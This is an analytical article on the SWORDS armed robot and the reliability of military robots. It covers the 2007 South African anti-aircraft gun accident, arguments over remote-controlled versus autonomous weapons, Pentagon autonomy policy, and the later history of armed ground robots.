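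*The grim reality of robots at war* (Sharkey, 2008), a newsletter article, makes the same call for legislation. Scientific American reported that Sharkey also proposed a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the rules of war. Computers at the time could not pick out a cow in a barnyard scene. Software now does that easily, but recognising a combatant is a different problem because it depends on what a person is doing and intends to do.

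A robot like SWORDS could plausibly lead to more autonomous ones. The radio link was its weak spot, and Strange Horizons argued that the difficulty of controlling robots by radio would push the Pentagon towards machines that didn't need radio control. Each robot also needed its own operator, so an army that wanted to use fewer soldiers had a motive to automate.

Foster-Miller's next robot, MAARS, was also remote-controlled. Much of the recent progress in autonomy has been in software separate from the gun. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should now count as a weapon system in its own right.

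Sharkey was right about the general direction. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command in the autumn of 2026 and that an internal memo set deadlines for it two months later. But there is little sign that SWORDS did much to bring this about.

### Evidence that military robots fail

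The US Office of Naval Research funded one of the first long studies of robot ethics in war, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008). In it, Lin, Bekey and Abney listed SWORDS under "Military robotics failures". They cited early reports of guns aimed at friendly soldiers, then the later denial and the admission of malfunctions during development. They added that the full story did not appear to have emerged.

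They were less careful in opening the passage with the statement that military robots "have already failed on the battlefield" and giving SWORDS as the first example, since no named source places an uncommanded movement in Iraq. They cited "Page, 2008", apparently The Register's half-joking article, for the claim about friendly soldiers, which is an awkward choice because they warn in the same passage about hype filling the gaps in public knowledge.

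It is also doubtful that SWORDS met their own definition of a robot, which excludes machines that depend entirely on human control, such as a toy car tethered to a remote. They wrote that SWORDS could steer itself towards a target by satellite navigation, but Dean and Zecca, who worked on it, described a soldier driving it with joysticks.

As their second example, Lin and colleagues wrote that a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon" of the South African army malfunctioned in October 2007 and killed nine soldiers.

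The accident happened on 12 October at the Lohatla training centre. The defence minister described it to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the row. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

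Reports disagree about how many shots were fired and how quickly. Lekota said there were 15 to 20, which were fired in an eighth of a second according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). That would be at least 7,200 rounds a minute from one barrel, which is not credible for a gun of this size. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gave a more believable figure of eight shells in two seconds.

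The gun had an electric mode, in which the barrels moved within limits set by a computer, but the crews had set all eight guns to manual, in which they sighted the gun on its target and clamped the barrel in position. The "semi-autonomous" label therefore describes a capability that was not in use when the gun killed people.

In January 2008, a military board of inquiry announced that a mechanical failure was to blame. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turned the gun from side to side had broken. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign. The army and the police ruled out software and human negligence.

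Richard Young, who ran a South African defence electronics company, was sure there had been negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the gun's end-stops were missing. End-stops are physical blocks that keep a gun from turning beyond a chosen arc, and he said they would also have cut its electrical and hydraulic power. His objection is about who was to blame, and it is compatible with the board's account of what broke.

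Lin and colleagues finished their study almost eleven months after the inquiry was announced, but relied on a press report from 2007. They repeated the description in *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009). Readers of either version would probably assume that a computer had gone wrong.

The South African accident is relevant to SWORDS because the crew was already firing when the gun swung. Most of the safeguards on SWORDS prevented shots that nobody had ordered. They would have done little if the mount or chassis had slipped during a burst that the operator had ordered. A physical stop works at once, but an operator would need to see the movement on a video screen and react while the M249 fired about 12 rounds a second.

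### Whether a remote-controlled gun tells us anything about autonomous ones

The main objection to citing SWORDS as evidence against autonomous weapons is that a soldier drove, aimed and fired the robot, so its faults don't show how well a machine would decide whom to shoot.

A 2016 post on Opinio Juris made the same distinction. It argued that armed robots of this kind raise legal questions much like those about drones, such as whether the operator can tell combatants from civilians through a camera and whether having the robot makes soldiers readier to use force. The answers may differ between guarding a remote mountain camp and fighting in a crowded city, but in both cases a person decides whether to use force.

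The reply is that autonomous weapons also have wires, radios and motors, and a loose wire can move a gun whether a soldier or a computer is supposed to be aiming it. The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, also define failure broadly. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield among the possible causes. The concern is that a failure might lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. A gun that moves without firing does not meet that definition, but a second fault that made it fire could cause such an engagement.

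The reply is correct, but it proves less than its supporters might want. A gun with a human crew killed nine people beside it when a gearbox connection broke, so faults like this are an argument against powered gun mounts in general and are not caused by autonomy.

Whether a weapon is autonomous affects what happens after a fault. An operator who saw the SWORDS gun drift could hold fire and use the kill switch. If nobody is watching an autonomous weapon, the same broken joint might go unnoticed until the weapon fires. The autonomous weapon would be safer in one respect, because it needs no radio command to aim and so can't act on one that arrives eight seconds late.

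Lin and colleagues also worried about software with millions of lines, because teams of programmers write it, no single person knows all of it, and its parts can interact in ways nobody has tested. SWORDS doesn't support this worry either, since Foster-Miller's three admitted cases involved a wire, a solder joint and an overheated motor, all of which engineers have long understood.

### A case against armed robots that needs no malfunction

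The objection does not apply to Lisa Shay's Naval War College paper, because she was criticizing remote-controlled robots. She wrote that stopping the SWORDS test was wise whether the reason was technical or a matter of policy. She recommended that American commanders not use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan, and gave three arguments.

The first argument is about the law of armed conflict, which requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Shay argued that a robot makes this harder. A soldier on the spot can use all his senses, while an operator has only a camera's narrow, coarse picture and perhaps a microphone. Concrete and steel weaken the radio signal, so in a city the operator has to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot and also watch for threats to himself.

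Her second argument comes from counterinsurgency doctrine, in which success depends on winning over the population. A robot that drives into a home and opens fire shows no respect for the people living there and suggests to them that the United States would sooner endanger civilians than its own soldiers.

The third argument is about the military profession. Shay argued that soldiers gain the right to inflict harm by accepting that they may be harmed, and that using a robot purely to avoid risk breaks this bargain. She was also worried about the soldiers who would operate the robots. In a 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, only about 40% agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and around 10% admitted to mistreating them or damaging their property. She thought it premature to give these troops a weapon that put them further from the effects of their actions.

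Lin and colleagues cited the same survey in favour of military robots, arguing that machines feel no anger and take no revenge. This conflicts less with Shay's conclusion than it seems to, because Lin and colleagues were thinking of robots that would make their own decisions, whereas Shay was thinking of remotely controlled ones. Remote control leaves decisions to soldiers, whose attitudes the survey had measured, so any flaws in their judgement remain.

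Shay's first argument is open to challenge. Joe Dyer, who ran iRobot's military division, said that "a robot can shoot second", according to Strange Horizons. A soldier in a doorway may have to fire before he is sure, while an operator who risks only a machine can wait for a better look. Shay compared how well each can see but didn't consider how much time each has to look. Her point about operators standing close by partly answers this, since they may be under fire too.

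Supporters of armed robots also asked why a machine gun on tracks should be worse than a missile on a Predator drone. Shay replied that a drone can reach targets in remote mountains where there are no American troops, while the operator of a ground robot is already near the target and could use his own weapon. Her reply seems right for the house searches she had in mind, but it is weaker for guarding a base, where the robot spares a sentry from standing in the open. Her second argument is much weaker in a war between regular armies, where neither side is trying to win the trust of people in the line of fire.

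### A lesson in lost trust

Magnuson wrote in his column that a lack of trust between humans and robots "can kill off a technology", and called SWORDS an early example.

Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who worked on requirements for soldiers' equipment at Fort Benning, had opposed sending SWORDS into combat. His reasons appear in *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action*, a 2009 article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. He doubted the robot's mechanical reliability and thought the training was ineffective: "Nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot." The article lists top-heavy weapons and uncontrolled gun movements among the robot's limitations. Like Fahey, England warned that a mistake with an armed robot, especially a civilian death, could set research back by a decade.

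England had been sceptical of robots until he saw them search caves in Afghanistan in 2002, and he then spent years writing requirements for more. Soldiers were fond of the unarmed TALON, and one unit promoted its TALON to staff sergeant, according to Strange Horizons. The distrust was specific to the armed version, and on England's account it was a reasonable engineering judgement. Calling it a "lack of trust" is slightly misleading, because that suggests the problem lay with the officers.

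A frightening fault does not always end a programme. Strange Horizons says, without giving a source, that a Predator malfunctioned over the Balkans and nearly crashed into a primary school, yet the military remained as enthusiastic about the aircraft as before. If the story is accurate, the difference is probably that commanders knew what they wanted a Predator for, which few could say about SWORDS. Magnuson's lesson applies best to a weapon whose usefulness is still in doubt.

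### Later retellings and the Pentagon's directive

The story kept changing after the corrections of 2008. A 2016 Defense One article, excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Iraq Is Preparing an Armed Robot to Fight ISIS*, presented Fahey's remark about the gun as his explanation for why the robots were withdrawn, although he had denied in writing that they were. According to Opinio Juris, Defense One linked to the *Wired* article whose addendum reported that the robots were still in place.

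An undated entry in an anonymous online catalogue of weapons, *TALON SWORDS*, goes much further. It lists the robot as withdrawn "after pointing weapon at own forces" and attributes the fault to a "feedback loop in the drive and targeting systems". According to the entry, the incident "directly influenced" Pentagon policies on human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons. The entry gives no sources.

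A feedback loop between driving and aiming does not fit the design of SWORDS, because it would need a mount that adjusted the gun as the vehicle moved, and the SWORDS mount was not stabilised. The loop also does not resemble any of the three faults that Foster-Miller admitted.

An influence on policy is harder to rule out, but nothing appears to support it. The relevant policy would be Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, more than four years after the SWORDS story, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on remotely operated armed platforms, and is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. People who remembered SWORDS might well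 have wanted such rules, but so might anyone else who had thought about armed robots.

The catalogue also makes the policy sound stricter than it is. The directive sets requirements that a weapon has to meet. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, by early September. While the update was pending, Just Security noted that "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning. The 2023 text appears to remain in force.

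### Armed ground robots after SWORDS

Fahey had feared that a serious accident would keep the Army from fielding an armed robot for 10 to 20 years. At first there was hardly any delay. England persuaded Foster-Miller to base the design of MAARS on what the Army had learned from SWORDS, and the first one shipped to Iraq two months after Fahey's talk. According to AFCEA's *From Beanbags to Bomblets*, it had an M240B machine gun and could also fire anything from beanbags to high-explosive grenades, and its operator could warn people off with loudspeakers and a green laser before shooting.

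MAARS also stalled. A Marine Corps laboratory funded the robot, and it performed well in a mock village at Fort Benning in 2010. But almost a decade after SWORDS went to Iraq, Magnuson found no armed ground robots in the American inventory and no funded programme to buy any. Seffers reports in *Robots Arming for Combat Duty* that three Army units did prepare to take armed robots to Afghanistan. Those robots had non-lethal weapons and were to protect fixed sites, much as SWORDS had done from behind sandbags.

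Freedberg (2017) reported in *Armed Robots* that the Army spent $521 million on robotics in 2017, with 79% going to aerial drones rather than ground robots. It spent only $20.6 million on buying ground vehicles, almost all of them for clearing mines and roadside bombs.

Other countries went ahead with armed robots. Iraq built Alrobot, a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun and rockets, which apparently first saw combat at Mosul in 2016, according to Popular Science's *Iraq's War Robot Makes Battlefield Debut At Mosul*. By 2026 Ukraine was using machine-gun robots in combat. In the United States, an armed four-legged robot received clearance in May 2026, but only for evaluation.

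That is 18 years after Fahey spoke, so the length of the American delay fits his forecast. But he predicted that a serious accident would cause the delay, and no serious accident with SWORDS is known. Either a much smaller scare was enough, or the Army delayed because it had no settled use for the robots and preferred to spend its money on drones. The second explanation seems more likely, because the Marines and the Army kept testing armed robots after 2008 and still didn't buy them.
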